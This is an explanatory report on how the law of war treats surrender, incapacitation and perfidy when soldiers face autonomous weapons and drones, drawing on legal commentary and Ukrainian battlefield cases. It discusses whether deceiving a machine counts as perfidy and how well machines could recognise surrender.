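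Even one weapon would need several standards for when a fighter is hors de combat, or out of the fight. Umbrello and Wood describe an autonomous Reaper, a large American drone, on its way to kill an insurgent leader. It passes over a company of heavily armed fighters in the hills who cannot harm it, so they are arguably hors de combat. If the same drone is protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground, it may attack the fighters. Umbrello and Wood make a similar point about cities. During an assault, enemy fighters can still harm civilians, so even outmatched fighters remain targets. Once the attackers hold the city, many more people are in their power. Districts may change hands from day to day, so commanders would need to be able to change a weapon's rules just as quickly.

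Under Umbrello and Wood's theory, a target profile that described only a person's posture and equipment would not be enough to determine whether that person was out of the fight, because the answer also depends on the weapon's armour and on who else is nearby. The theory also has the odd consequence that the harder a weapon is to damage, the fewer people it may lawfully attack. Umbrello and Wood say that the law requires autonomous weapons to be able to make such judgements, but they do not say that current or near-future machines could.

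### The supply train

The theory seems to protect too many people. Tanks and their crews on a train to a distant front cannot harm anyone today, and the crews may have no defence against an air strike, yet attacking the train is legal. Umbrello and Wood raise this objection themselves and concede that they have no direct response to it.

They argue indirectly in two ways. They point to the sleeping soldier as evidence that the law already treats similar cases differently. They also change the example so that the train is stuck behind a deep river and every strong bridge is down. They argue that the crews should then count as out of combat, because their tanks cannot reach the war. In a note they add that an army might still destroy the tanks if it could do so without harming the crews, and that much depends on how certain it is that the bridges will stay down.

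The stranded train does not save the original argument, because the Iraqi platoon in the desert is more like the moving train. The platoon could walk away and meet coalition infantry the next morning, as could the company in the hills. Umbrello and Wood accept elsewhere that people a drone strikes may count as being in combat if they are in a position to harm others, but they do not say how soon or how close by that harm must be. If tomorrow's fighting counts, the platoon is a lawful target even for tanks travelling alone. If only the next few minutes count, the rule protects so much of an army at any moment that it no longer resembles what states do. Umbrello and Wood also acknowledge that the platoon need not count as hors de combat, and that people can reasonably disagree about when one side is in another's power.

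### What "in the power of" covers

The treaty's history gives some support to a broad reading. Goodman notes that the 1929 prisoner of war convention covered people who had been "captured", while its 1949 successor covered those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. In 1977 Article 41 protected anyone who "is in the power" of an adverse party, which according to the ICRC's commentary includes people not yet apprehended. The commentary adds that land forces may have an adversary at their mercy through "overwhelmingly superior firing power", to the point where they can force him to stop fighting. One reason it gives for not requiring surrender is that some armies forbid their soldiers to surrender even when they have no means of defence left.

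A tank brigade facing riflemen comes close to that description. But the commentary's test is whether one side can make the other stop, and Umbrello and Wood's is whether the weaker side can do any harm. The two tests give different results once infantry join the tanks. The larger force can even more easily make the Iraqis stop, so the commentary gives no reason to withdraw their protection. Under Umbrello and Wood's test, the Iraqis lose it because they can harm the infantry. The tests may also give different results for the drone over the hills, which can kill the fighters below but may be unable to make them put down their weapons.

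Other lawyers read the article more narrowly. One influential view, which Goodman sets out to rebut, is that soldiers may kill an enemy combatant wherever they find him until he offers to surrender. Ian Henderson, who wrote a book on the law of targeting, argues that the negotiating conference rejected protection for people who are merely defenceless. He cites a failed Brazilian amendment that would have covered anyone with no "possibility of defence". Goodman replies that the ICRC's draft already contained nearly the same phrase, and that Brazil's amendment was mainly about how to define surrender. But he acknowledges that a few states objected to the phrase, and it does not appear in the final text.

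Military manuals fall somewhere in between. The US Navy's 1987 handbook protects combatants who have surrendered or are "no longer capable of resistance", and Goodman lists similar provisions from more than a dozen countries. This wording covers one of his examples, a fighter who has lost his last weapon and is surrounded by enemy soldiers with their rifles raised, but shouts that he will not surrender. The wording is much harder to apply to an armed platoon that could fight someone else tomorrow.

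Umbrello and Wood are therefore right that a fighter's status can depend on the attacker's capabilities as well as the target's, as the sleeping soldier also shows. Their stronger claim, that armed and healthy soldiers are out of the fight whenever they cannot hurt the force in front of them, goes beyond the manuals and much of the commentary. A standard based on control would still vary between weapons, but it would depend on whether the attacking force could compel or capture someone rather than on how thick its armour was.

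### Sergeant Blackman

On 15 September 2011 a Royal Marines patrol in Helmand, Afghanistan, found a Taliban fighter whom an Apache helicopter had badly wounded. The marines took his weapons and moved him out of view of a surveillance camera. Their leader, Sergeant Alexander Blackman, then shot him in the chest with a pistol. A marine's helmet camera recorded Blackman telling the others that he had just broken the Geneva Convention and that the matter should go no further.

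The wounded man was protected under every reading above, since he was disarmed, badly hurt and in the patrol's hands. Because the war was not between states, the relevant treaty rule was Article 3, which all four Geneva Conventions share. The article's ban on murder covers intentional and reckless killing but not a purely accidental death, according to the ICRC's commentary, *Article 3 Common to the Four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016).

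At his court martial in 2013, Blackman said he had believed the man was already dead. The court did not accept this and convicted him of murder. In 2017 the Court Martial Appeal Court reduced the conviction to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility, after hearing psychiatric evidence that he had had an adjustment disorder, a reaction to severe stress. The appeal concerned Blackman's state of mind and did not change the wounded man's legal status. Better skill at recognising wounds would not have saved the man, because Blackman already knew that the man was wounded and that the law forbade killing him.

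## How does the possibility of a fake surrender change the judgment?

A patrol that spares everyone lying still will sometimes spare a man who is waiting to shoot. Any sign that protects a fighter is also useful to an enemy who wants to come closer or get away. The law of war forbids some of these deceptions and permits others.

### What perfidy is

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I defines perfidy as leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Its examples include feigning surrender, feigning incapacitation by wounds or sickness, and posing as a civilian. *Law-of-War Perfidy* reports that even Cornelius van Bynkershoek, an eighteenth-century Dutch jurist who was exceptionally permissive about what armies may do, disapproved of perfidy.

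Article 37 bans only killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, so perfidy that leads to none of these does not breach it. Price (2020), in an article on perfidy in cyber warfare, gives the example of a commander who sends a few men forward under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This meets the definition of perfidy but does not break the rule against it. The commander has still acted unlawfully, because a separate article bans improper use of the flag of truce, whatever the result.

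It is less clear whether the separate ban covers raised hands. A soldier who fakes a surrender solely to escape may therefore break neither rule. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues that the law should also prohibit attempts, because much now depends on whether the trick succeeds.

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that customary law extends the ban on perfidy to civil wars. According to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), the ICRC holds that the customary rule covers capture, but the United States does not accept this. On the American view, a force not bound by the Protocol would not breach the customary rule if it feigned surrender only to take prisoners.

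### Ruses and silence

Armies may still deceive each other about the military situation, and Article 37 lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Perfidy is different because it misleads the enemy about who has legal protection.

Davit Khachatryan tests this distinction on a First World War story in Articles of War's *The Tin Can Ruse* (2026). Allied soldiers supposedly threw tins of meat into German trenches until the Germans welcomed them and called for more, then threw a live grenade. Khachatryan acknowledges that the story may be apocryphal and that the trick comes close to a betrayal of trust, but he concludes that it was lawful because the Germans were relying on their experience of earlier tins, not on any legal protection.

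Troops who merely stop shooting are also acting lawfully. Sparrow writes that it is not perfidious to cease fire in front of a stronger force in the hope of escaping its attention or seeming not worth attacking. Such troops have not told the enemy anything. But declaring or clearly demonstrating that they want a ceasefire while planning to betray the enemy may be perfidy, according to Cottier's commentary, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

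A machine could easily mistake a pause in firing for surrender. Kryńska lists ceasing fire among the signs of surrender that ICRC texts recognise. A weapon that treated ceasing fire alone as surrender would spare many soldiers who had never offered to give up. If they started shooting again, they would not be committing perfidy, because the error would be in how the weapon's designers had defined surrender.

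### Whether deceiving a machine counts

Lawyers disagree about whether a fighter can commit perfidy against a machine. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, discusses a scenario from the weapons lawyer William Boothby, in which an adversary uses a white flag to make a weapon hold fire, as it is programmed to do, and attacks personnel. If a human operates the weapon remotely, the adversary has deceived the operator. If the weapon acts alone, it is unclear whose confidence the adversary has betrayed.

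*AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) describes a scenario in which one machine deceives another and exploits its compliance with the law. A surveillance system recommends sparing a convoy, and a weapons platform accepts the recommendation. The convoy, which is also unmanned, then releases munitions that cause human casualties.

Price argues that perfidy requires a deceived human. Article 37 refers to an adversary's confidence and belief, and in his view computers store and process information but do not believe anything. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refers to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts split over whether malware that kills someone by deceiving his pacemaker is perfidy. The majority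 said it was, and Price sides with the minority.

The person deceived can be someone other than the victim. In another example from the manual, a unit emails an offer to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers sent to accept it. This is perfidy even if none of those soldiers knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them. A fighter who feigns surrender to a drone may likewise deceive an operator watching the video. If nobody is watching, he has not committed perfidy on Price's reading, although he becomes a lawful target again as soon as he attacks.

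Price adds that deceiving a computer does not threaten the rule's purpose, which is to protect reliable communication between enemies and the safety of protected people. This is hard to accept for surrender. If raised hands repeatedly deceive a commander's weapons, he will probably have them set to give the gesture less weight, and he may tell his soldiers to trust it less too. Someone who surrenders sincerely may then be killed because of earlier tricks that deceived only machines.

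Khachatryan thinks current law would "almost certainly" treat exploiting a machine's learned expectations as a ruse. His example concerns behaviour that a system classes as non-threatening. A feigned surrender is a harder case, because a weapon that holds fire when someone raises their hands is designed to do so to comply with the law.

### What fake surrenders have done to real ones

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iraqis pretended to surrender in at least two ambushes, then opened fire on the US Marines who approached, killing some of the Marines. Some of the attackers wore civilian clothes. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers became much more cautious afterwards and far more likely to shoot Iraqi soldiers who did not behave correctly while surrendering.

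The reaction in Sri Lanka was more extreme. In February 2001, during the civil war against the Tamil Tigers, the army reported killing many Tigers but taking few prisoners. Its chief said that the Tigers often faked surrender, hiding armed fighters and suicide bombers among those giving themselves up. Soldiers therefore shot Tigers on sight, and few would risk taking one prisoner.

Both accounts come from a commentary that the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, published within a week of the invasion of Iraq. Neither compares how many surrenders soldiers accepted before and after the deceptions. The Sri Lankan army chief also had an obvious reason to blame the enemy for his lack of prisoners. Still, fake surrenders could plausibly make soldiers less willing to accept real ones. British soldiers at Goose Green died after walking towards a white flag, even though the Argentines may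 not have intended a trick.

The two armies' reactions differ legally. The Americans, as described, became stricter about what each surrendering person did, which can be lawful if the person disobeys reasonable orders or makes a hostile move. Soldiers who shoot every Tiger on sight give none of them a chance to surrender. That practice looks like denial of quarter, which customary law also forbids in civil wars, if the army chief described it accurately and his officers tolerated it.

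### Weapons that always hold fire, and weapons that learn not to

Sparrow argues that targets could easily exploit a weapon that could not recognise perfidy. They would signal surrender whenever they were vulnerable and resume fighting once it had moved on. Human troops can also fall for this, but they can disarm people, guard them and report what they did. Unless the weapon recorded or transmitted footage, the deception might go undiscovered and unpunished.

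A designer could make the weapon require stronger evidence of surrender after each deception, but one fake surrender does not prove that the next is fake. Sparrow accepts that a machine might plausibly recognise perfidy when a unit "surrenders" and then opens fire as soon as the attack stops. If the same unit signals surrender again, an attack would be justified only if the machine had great confidence that the first surrender was fake and that the unit's intentions were the same this time. Men who faked a surrender at noon may have run out of ammunition by three o'clock and really want to surrender. Under Article 41, people keep the right to surrender even if they have abused it before, although a court may later try them for the abuse.

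If the weapon's suspicion extends from one unit to everyone who makes the same gesture, sincere people bear the cost of other people's lies.

Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will probably be unable to take prisoners. An enemy who knows this can surrender to one, gain protection from attack, and remain free to fight later. Sparrow argues that if no troops are near enough to take the enemy prisoner, he would be within his rights to take up arms again after a reasonable time, but does not say how long that is.

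The law already accepts that some released prisoners will return to the war. A patrol that decides to release a prisoner can tell him so, but when a drone flies off, a soldier who has surrendered to it cannot know whether it has released him or is low on fuel. Suppose one soldier means to surrender, waits an hour for someone to collect him, and then walks back to his unit, while another raises his hands only to make the drone leave. If both are fighting again by evening, footage of the surrenders may not show which one was fake.

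Sparrow fears that armies would come to suspect that every surrender to a machine was perfidy, which he calls "disastrous". Kryńska is more hopeful that a machine could accept a surrender, but she does not explain who would take the person into custody.

### How lying changes the meaning of raised hands

How well raised hands indicate surrender depends on how often other fighters raise them falsely. Suppose a weapon that detects raised hands perfectly encounters 1,000 enemy fighters, of whom 100 mean to surrender and 90 of those raise their hands. The table shows the results if 1% of the other 900 raise their hands falsely, and if 20% do.

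| Out of 1,000 fighters | 1% of the others fake | 20% of the others fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere raised hands | 90 | 90 |
| False raised hands | 9 | 180 |
| All raised hands | 99 | 270 |
| Share that are sincere | 91% | 33% |

The sincere share falls from about 91% to about 33%, although the detector and the people who mean to surrender have not changed. With these numbers, the sincere share is 0.1 / (0.1 + *f*), where *f* is the proportion of the others who fake surrender. It is one half when *f* is 10%.

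The value of *f* depends partly on the weapon. If the weapon reliably spares anyone with raised hands, faking surrender becomes useful and more fighters will do it. A test done before anyone has a reason to fake could measure the detector correctly and still be a poor guide to later surrenders.

Distrusting raised hands can also make them a less reliable sign of surrender. Suppose the weapon's owners respond to fakes by having it fire on some people with raised hands, and half of those who would have surrendered decide to keep fighting. Only 50 of the 1,000 now mean to surrender, and 45 of them raise their hands. If 20% of the other 950 still fake, there are 190 false signals, and the share of signals that are sincere drops to 19%. Faking would also be less useful once the weapon fired on raised hands, so the share who fake might fall below 20%. Because each side keeps reacting to the other,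 no single figure describes how trustworthy the gesture is.

### Signals that cost a faker more

Economists and biologists use signalling theory to work out when a message deserves belief even though the sender might gain by lying. The economist Michael Spence set out a well-known version in 1973, using job applicants as his example. An employer can infer something about applicants' ability from a qualification if able applicants can get it with less money or effort than others need.

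A soldier gives up almost nothing by raising his hands, and he can lower them again a second later. If he leaves cover, he gives up a position that he needs only if he plans to fight on. Dropping his weapon also takes away his means of attack, which he no longer wants if his surrender is sincere. A faker gives up the most by walking into custody, because it normally ends his part in the war. If he is faking in order to escape, he gains nothing by being captured.

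According to the theory, faking surrender stops being worthwhile when the faker would lose more by sending the signal than he would gain from being spared. Sincere people will still send it as long as they lose less than they gain. A faker would lose most by being taken prisoner, so he risks little by pretending to surrender to a weapon that cannot take prisoners. This is why Sparrow's worries about deception and custody belong together.

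A surrender signal that requires giving something up is reliable only if a faker would want to keep that thing. For the suicide bombers whom the Sri Lankan army described, walking towards their captors was part of the attack. A fighter may also drop a rifle and keep a grenade. Some people who sincerely want to surrender cannot send the signal, such as a soldier whose own side will shoot him if he leaves his trench.

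Dropping weapons, leaving cover and raising hands are signals that do not help with feigned incapacitation, because an unconscious soldier cannot give them and a faker can easily lie still. They are also hard for machines to read. Sparrow considers it much harder for a robot to recognise them than to pick out soldiers in a scene.

### When suspicion justifies fire

In the table's second column, two out of three people who raise their hands are faking surrender. A weapon that fired whenever a surrender was more likely false than true would attack all 270 of them, including the 90 who meant it. Those 90 behave exactly as they did in the first column, and their protection under Article 41 depends on their own conduct, regardless of how many of their comrades are faking.

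With a probability threshold, fighters who faked surrender often enough could also remove the protection of those who surrendered sincerely. Someone would have to set the threshold by deciding how many sincere people a force may kill to avoid one deception, and the treaty has no provision for such a trade. A force that decided in advance to ignore all raised hands would come close to denying quarter.

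The probability that a surrender is fake still matters, because recent ambushes nearby are part of the circumstances in which soldiers have to recognise a surrender. They give soldiers good reason to stay behind cover, keep their distance and order people to stop or show their hands. New Zealand's military doctrine, which Jasutis and colleagues cite, holds that the enemy does not dictate when and where he surrenders. Soldiers can make him wait for a lull in the fighting or for more of their own troops to arrive. These precautions protect the soldiers and make faking a surrender riskier.

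Soldiers do not have to prove perfidy before firing on someone who surrenders and then commits a hostile act. An armed man whose gesture is ambiguous may still be a lawful target.

The hard case is a person who has clearly signalled surrender and has not yet done anything hostile. Sparrow, citing Coleman, accepts that soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if they can reasonably conclude that the surrender is perfidious. This fits awkwardly with Article 41, which does not mention sincerity. The two are easiest to reconcile if the soldiers' conclusion must rest on evidence about these particular people at that moment. Seeing a man with raised hands signal to hidden comrades to get ready to fire would be such evidence, but knowing only that other men faked a surrender last week would not.

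Soldiers often have to act quickly on suspicion because waiting could get them killed. When an unmanned weapon has no friendly troops nearby, waiting risks only the weapon and its mission, so its users have less excuse for letting it fire before a person who appears to be surrendering makes a hostile move. A gun guarding a crowded base can't wait as long, because the people behind it would be in danger if it wrongly spared an attacker.

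## What has happened when soldiers surrendered to drones and ground robots?

Soldiers have surrendered to unmanned machines since at least 1991, and Ukraine now has an official procedure for it. As far as the published accounts show, a person watching through the machine's camera always decided whether to hold fire, and soldiers on the ground took the prisoners.

### Faylaka Island, 1991

During the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri used a Pioneer, a small propeller-driven reconnaissance drone, to direct its 16-inch guns against Iraqi defences on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. A second battleship, USS Wisconsin, then flew its own Pioneer low over the island so that the defenders would hear the engine. Expecting more shells, they waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at the drone. According to the US Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)* (2020), the drone's crew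 called their captain and asked, "Sir, they want to surrender, what should I do with them?"

Accounts of the incident differ. A Navy history on GulfLINK credits the Missouri's drone and describes hundreds of Iraqis waving white flags, while Jasutis and colleagues mention several soldiers, whom coalition troops later landed to collect. *Drone of the Day*, a post about the Pioneer, says the Navy's story was "completely debunked" in the book *Unmanned*. The Navy insists that a surrender happened, and adds that all its drone units saw Iraqis trying to signal at various times, "possibly" to surrender. The crews had no way to ask the people they saw waving what they meant.

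### Ukraine's instructions

In November 2022 Ukraine released a video of a Russian soldier who threw down his weapon, raised his hands and followed a drone to the place of capture. Nobody had planned this, according to Deccan Herald's *Surrender to a drone*, but it persuaded the Ukrainian military that the idea could work more widely. On 13 December the General Staff published instructions in Russian, which Balachuk (2022), in *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones*, sets out:

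1. The soldier contacts a Ukrainian project called "I Want to Live", which gives him a place and a time.
2. He arrives punctually, because a quadcopter can stay in the air only briefly, and raises his hands when he sees it.
3. He follows the drone at walking pace to Ukrainian troops.
4. If its battery runs low and it leaves, he stays where he is and waits for another.

Jasutis and colleagues add that the operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender.

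The appointment removes much of the doubt before the drone takes off, because raised hands are easier to believe when the soldier has arranged to be there. But the appointment alone does not protect him. Wallace and Reeves argue in *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (Articles of War, 2023) that a soldier who contacts the project and then goes back to his unit is still a lawful target. In their view, he clearly expresses his intention to surrender only when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows it.

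It is unclear how many people have used the procedure. Jasutis and colleagues call it a great success and report more than 4,000 requests to surrender by early January 2023. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed 1.2 million inquiries in roughly the procedure's first five months. Both figures count contacts rather than surrenders, and some callers only wanted to know how to surrender if they ever had to. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote the ministry's figure in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), but could point to a video of only one completed surrender. The ministry had posted that video in November, so it may show the unplanned surrender.

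Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the drone's operator to a lone infantryman sent to meet a group of Russians and lead them back. Like the infantryman, the operator can see that the Russians are standing still with their hands up, acknowledge them and show them where to go. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte conclude that soldiers who follow the operator's directions have already surrendered to him, even if the drone is unarmed, since soldiers can also surrender to an unarmed medic. The captors would then owe them the food, shelter and medical care due to prisoners of war while they were still walking, and a quadcopter can provide little of that. On a stricter view, the surrender is not complete until the soldiers reach Ukrainian troops, though Article 41 should protect them from attack in the meantime.

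Jasutis and colleagues divide surrender into an attempt, a processing stage and completion. They discuss drones separately, but Ukraine's procedure changes each stage differently. During the attempt, a hotline or loudspeaker can convey much of what a soldier would otherwise have to communicate by gesture. During processing, the drone shows him where to walk, as soldiers normally would. It cannot search or restrain him, though, which Jasutis and colleagues advise captors to do immediately in case he has hidden weapons. Troops therefore still face that danger when he reaches the trench and they take him into custody, which completes the surrender. Jasutis and colleagues stress that people, not artificial intelligence, operate Ukraine's drones. If a force used AI instead, it would first have to establish whether the system could interpret signs of surrender.

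### Ruslan Anitin at Bakhmut

On 9 May 2023 Ruslan Anitin, a 30-year-old Russian draftee, surrendered to a Ukrainian drone near Bakhmut without having arranged it in advance. Stephen Kalin and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal reconstructed the surrender from drone footage and interviews, in a report that Low (2023) reproduced as *The Reason A Russian Soldier Surrendered To A Ukrainian Drone*.

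Ukrainian drones and mortars had been attacking Anitin's trench all day. By about five in the afternoon he was alone, with wounds to the head, chest and shoulder. He stood up without his rifle and gestured for the attacks to stop. He drew a finger across his neck and shook his head to ask the Ukrainians not to kill him.

The drone pilots, a few hundred feet away, feared a trap. One of them, call sign Boxer, had already sent an assault drone to kill Anitin. When he saw the high-definition images, he abandoned the attack and dropped the grenade short. The video also reached a command post a few miles away, where Colonel Pavlo Fedosenko of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred with other officers and told the pilots by radio to try to take Anitin alive.

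The two sides then worked out a way to communicate. The pilots moved a drone up and down for yes and from side to side for no. Anitin proposed through gestures that they also flash the drone's light once for yes and twice for no. Boxer wrote "Surrender follow the drone" in Russian on the packaging from his rations and weighted it with dirt, and a drone dropped it near the trench. Anitin climbed out to get it. "They made their will known, and I showed them that I agreed," he said later.

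Two drone units took turns leading him through the trenches and across no-man's land, changing batteries after about half an hour in the air. Russian artillery appeared to be aiming at him, and shrapnel brought down one of the drones. He ran the last stretch, then dropped to his knees and took off his helmet and flak jacket. Two Ukrainian soldiers pointed their rifles at him, pinned him down, tied his hands and put him in a Humvee.

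The pilots could judge whether Anitin was surrendering from his actions over time rather than from a single image. Their suspicion became harder to sustain as he answered their signals, left his trench and walked unarmed towards their lines, which a man who wanted only to escape would have had little reason to do. They could wait because no Ukrainian soldiers were within his reach, and they lost one drone by doing so.

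Several of his actions would have been misleading out of context. A finger drawn across the neck, for example, can be a threat. A sentry who saw only the final minute would have seen an enemy soldier running at his trench, much like the twenty runners in the exercise that Jasutis and colleagues set.

Boxer said he felt sorry for Anitin, although Anitin was an enemy. The law protected Anitin because he had clearly signalled his surrender, whether or not anyone pitied him.

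Other evidence supports the outline of this account. McCluskey, Dean and Voitovych report in *Ukrainians were ‘ready to eliminate’ Russian soldier before dramatic surrender, commander says* that Yuriy Fedorenko, who commanded the assault drone unit, confirmed to CNN that an armed drone had been ready to kill Anitin. But CNN saw only an edited video set to music, and Anitin spoke to the Journal in detention with a guard in the room.

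### Captures "without infantry"

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. The brigade called this a historic first but did not say when it happened, according to *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* (Fratsyvir, 2025). The soldiers' position, in Kharkiv Oblast, had withstood earlier infantry attacks. An explosive drone hit the dugout, and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines then blew up on top of it. As the brigade prepared to send in a second robot, two survivors threw out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* reports that a drone then led them down the road to waiting Ukrainian infantry.

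"Without infantry" therefore describes the assault but not the capture. The two men also surrendered in an unusual way, by throwing a written note from a hole. The note was clear, but a weapon that could detect only raised hands would have missed it. The operators understood it in time to hold back the second robot.

In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released footage of three Russians surrendering to one of its armed ground robots. They approached one at a time, removed their gear and lay down. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) describes the robot as autonomous. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated, despite the "AI" in the headline. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* also describes a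 remotely piloted vehicle, and explains that DevDroid's software helps operators detect and identify targets. Detecting a soldier is a much smaller task than deciding whether they have surrendered.

In another operation that January, a DevDroid ground robot carried a Russian prisoner away from the front after Ukrainian forces had captured him, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026).

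Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that more than 100 Russians laid down their arms over the winter because of unmanned systems. In April, President Zelenskyy claimed that, for the first time, unmanned platforms alone had taken a position and its defenders had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not identify the operation and suggests that he may have meant one north of Kharkiv the previous December. If so, the 3rd Assault Brigade had made much the same claim months earlier.

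### Pokrovsk and Operation Vivaldi

In July 2026 Ukraine's 425th Separate Assault Regiment published a video of three Russians following a drone with a loudspeaker to the regiment's positions near Pokrovsk. During the two-day operation, mortars shelled the Russian positions before the pilots sent a large quadcopter and told the men to lay down their weapons. Ukrainian soldiers bandaged the prisoners and gave them water, according to 24 Канал's *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on the video.

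A loudspeaker makes the operator's job easier in a way that a better camera would not. He can tell three men to leave their rifles and walk towards a tree line, then watch whether they do it. The men don't have to invent a signal, and obeying an order is harder to misread than a gesture.

Kyiv claims a much larger capture, of more than 250 Russians, in Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Donbas that used robots behind enemy lines and armoured vehicles packed with explosives. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, quote Andriy Biletskyi, commander of the Third Army Corps, as saying his forces airdropped robots with heavy guns more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Operators controlled the robots from command centres in Ukrainian-held territory. CNN could not independently verify the corps's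 video or the claims about the surrender, although some prominent Russian military bloggers complained that command failures and supply shortages had led to surrenders.

Even if the total is accurate, it does not mean that 250 people surrendered to robots. The video shows dozens of prisoners walking through a forest under human guard. Some describe eating bark and drinking from puddles. The corps's own chief of staff said the troops surrendered because they were surrounded without enough food or water, according to NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). The robots may have helped to surround these men, but the published accounts do not show how any of them signalled surrender or who first accepted it.

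### Wounded soldiers and failed surrenders

Two other men were with Anitin at Bakhmut, and neither survived. Shrapnel hit Dmitri Ivanov, a 21-year-old restaurant worker, in the lower back, and he shouted that he could not feel his legs. Moments later another explosion hit him, and he killed himself with a hand grenade. The third man, also seriously wounded, later shot himself.

The Journal reports that the drone pilots watched the Russians throughout. It does not say what caused the last explosion that hit Ivanov, or whether anyone had realised he could not move his legs. A paralysed man with a grenade may still be able to defend himself, so it is unclear whether Ivanov was already out of the fight. Anitin could stand up and plead with the camera, but Ivanov's clearest sign of injury was a shout, which a pilot watching video may not have heard.

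Many operators also see less than Boxer did. Pilots steer FPV drones by a live forward-facing view, and the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones warns that the low-resolution analogue cameras on many of these drones often make it difficult to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Most of these drones explode on impact, so the pilot has to decide whether to strike before the camera is closest to the target.

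Soldiers who try to surrender may also come under attack from their own side. On 20 July 2026 RT's *ВСУ атаковали FPV-дронами пытавшихся сдаться сослуживцев под Сумами* (2026) relayed a claim by RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet, that Ukrainian FPV drones had attacked Ukrainian soldiers trying to surrender in the Sumy region. Fedorenko made a similar accusation against Russia in 2023, saying that Anitin's comrades were firing at his back. Each claim comes from one side in the war and concerns the other's conduct. Such attacks would explain why a soldier who sincerely wants to surrender might run, hide or refuse to leave cover, although neither claim describes an attacker who failed to recognise an enemy's surrender.

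### If nobody is watching

These cases show that soldiers will try to surrender to a machine, and that an operator can recognise the attempt through a camera. None of them involved an autonomous weapon recognising a surrender. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) described Ukraine's ground robots as still mostly remotely operated, with autonomy generally limited to specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

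The legal argument for surrendering to a drone also depends on the operator. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's comparison with a lone infantryman works because the operator can confirm that the surrendering soldier intends to give up, answer him and guide him. An autonomous weapon would have to do all of that itself, or at least hold fire until a person could take over.

Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a set of recommendations for Ukraine's forces, makes the same assumption. It calls for human control over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. Operators should identify the target again in real time and suspend the attack if they doubt its status. When enemy soldiers surrender to an unmanned system, the force should use it to give them instructions where feasible. If an autonomous system loses contact with its operator, it should return to base,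 shut down or otherwise make itself safe. That would stop it from attacking a surrendering soldier, but it would also leave no one to accept his surrender.

The cases also don't show how often human operators judge correctly, because armies publish the surrenders that worked. An attacker's publicity is unlikely to include a man who was killed after raising his hands, or one who was spared by a drone and went back to fighting. Fedorov's figure of more than 100 surrenders leaves out everyone who tried to surrender and failed. Without records of such errors, nobody can calculate how often operators wrongly attack or mistakenly spare people, so the cases provide no human baseline for judging a machine.

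The publicity may also lead soldiers to expect that a drone has someone watching through it. Ukraine has spent years telling Russian soldiers that someone will see them if they raise their hands to a drone. A soldier usually can't tell whether the drone above him has an operator, so he may put down his rifle and step into the open in front of one without an operator.

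## How well can machines recognise surrender and injury?

Before the Ukrainian pilot Boxer called off his attack on Ruslan Anitin, he had to find a man in the picture, see that the man was unarmed and gesturing, and work out what the man wanted. A machine doing this without an operator would have to complete six steps.

| Step | What the machine has to establish | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
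| Detect a person | Somebody is there | Smoke, darkness or foliage hides him |
| Estimate posture | How he is holding his body and limbs | His hands are out of view, or the camera is directly above him |
| Follow the action | What he does over several seconds | The machine mixes up two men, or sees only part of a movement |
| Relate it to the surroundings | Where his weapon is, who is near him, what orders he has received | The decisive fact is outside the picture, as with a leaflet or a shouted order |
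| Infer status | Whether the law protects him | The machine takes an unconscious man for a sleeping one |
| Act | Whether to hold fire, and for how long | The answer comes too late, or his status changes again |

A weapon that fails to detect a person will not aim at him, although it may still hit him while attacking something else. Once it has detected him, a mistake at any later step could kill him. If a machine gets each of the four steps from posture to status right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Real errors are often linked (smoke that hides a man's hands may also hide his rifle), so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, a good score on one step is weak evidence that the machine can do the whole task.

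Winter, a law lecturer at Newcastle University, divided the related task of telling combatants from civilians into observation, recognition and judgement in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020). He concluded that machines might already surpass humans at observation and recognition but were far weaker at judgement, and argued that using autonomous weapons with the technology of the time would therefore be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that this kind of criticism misunderstands what the law requires.

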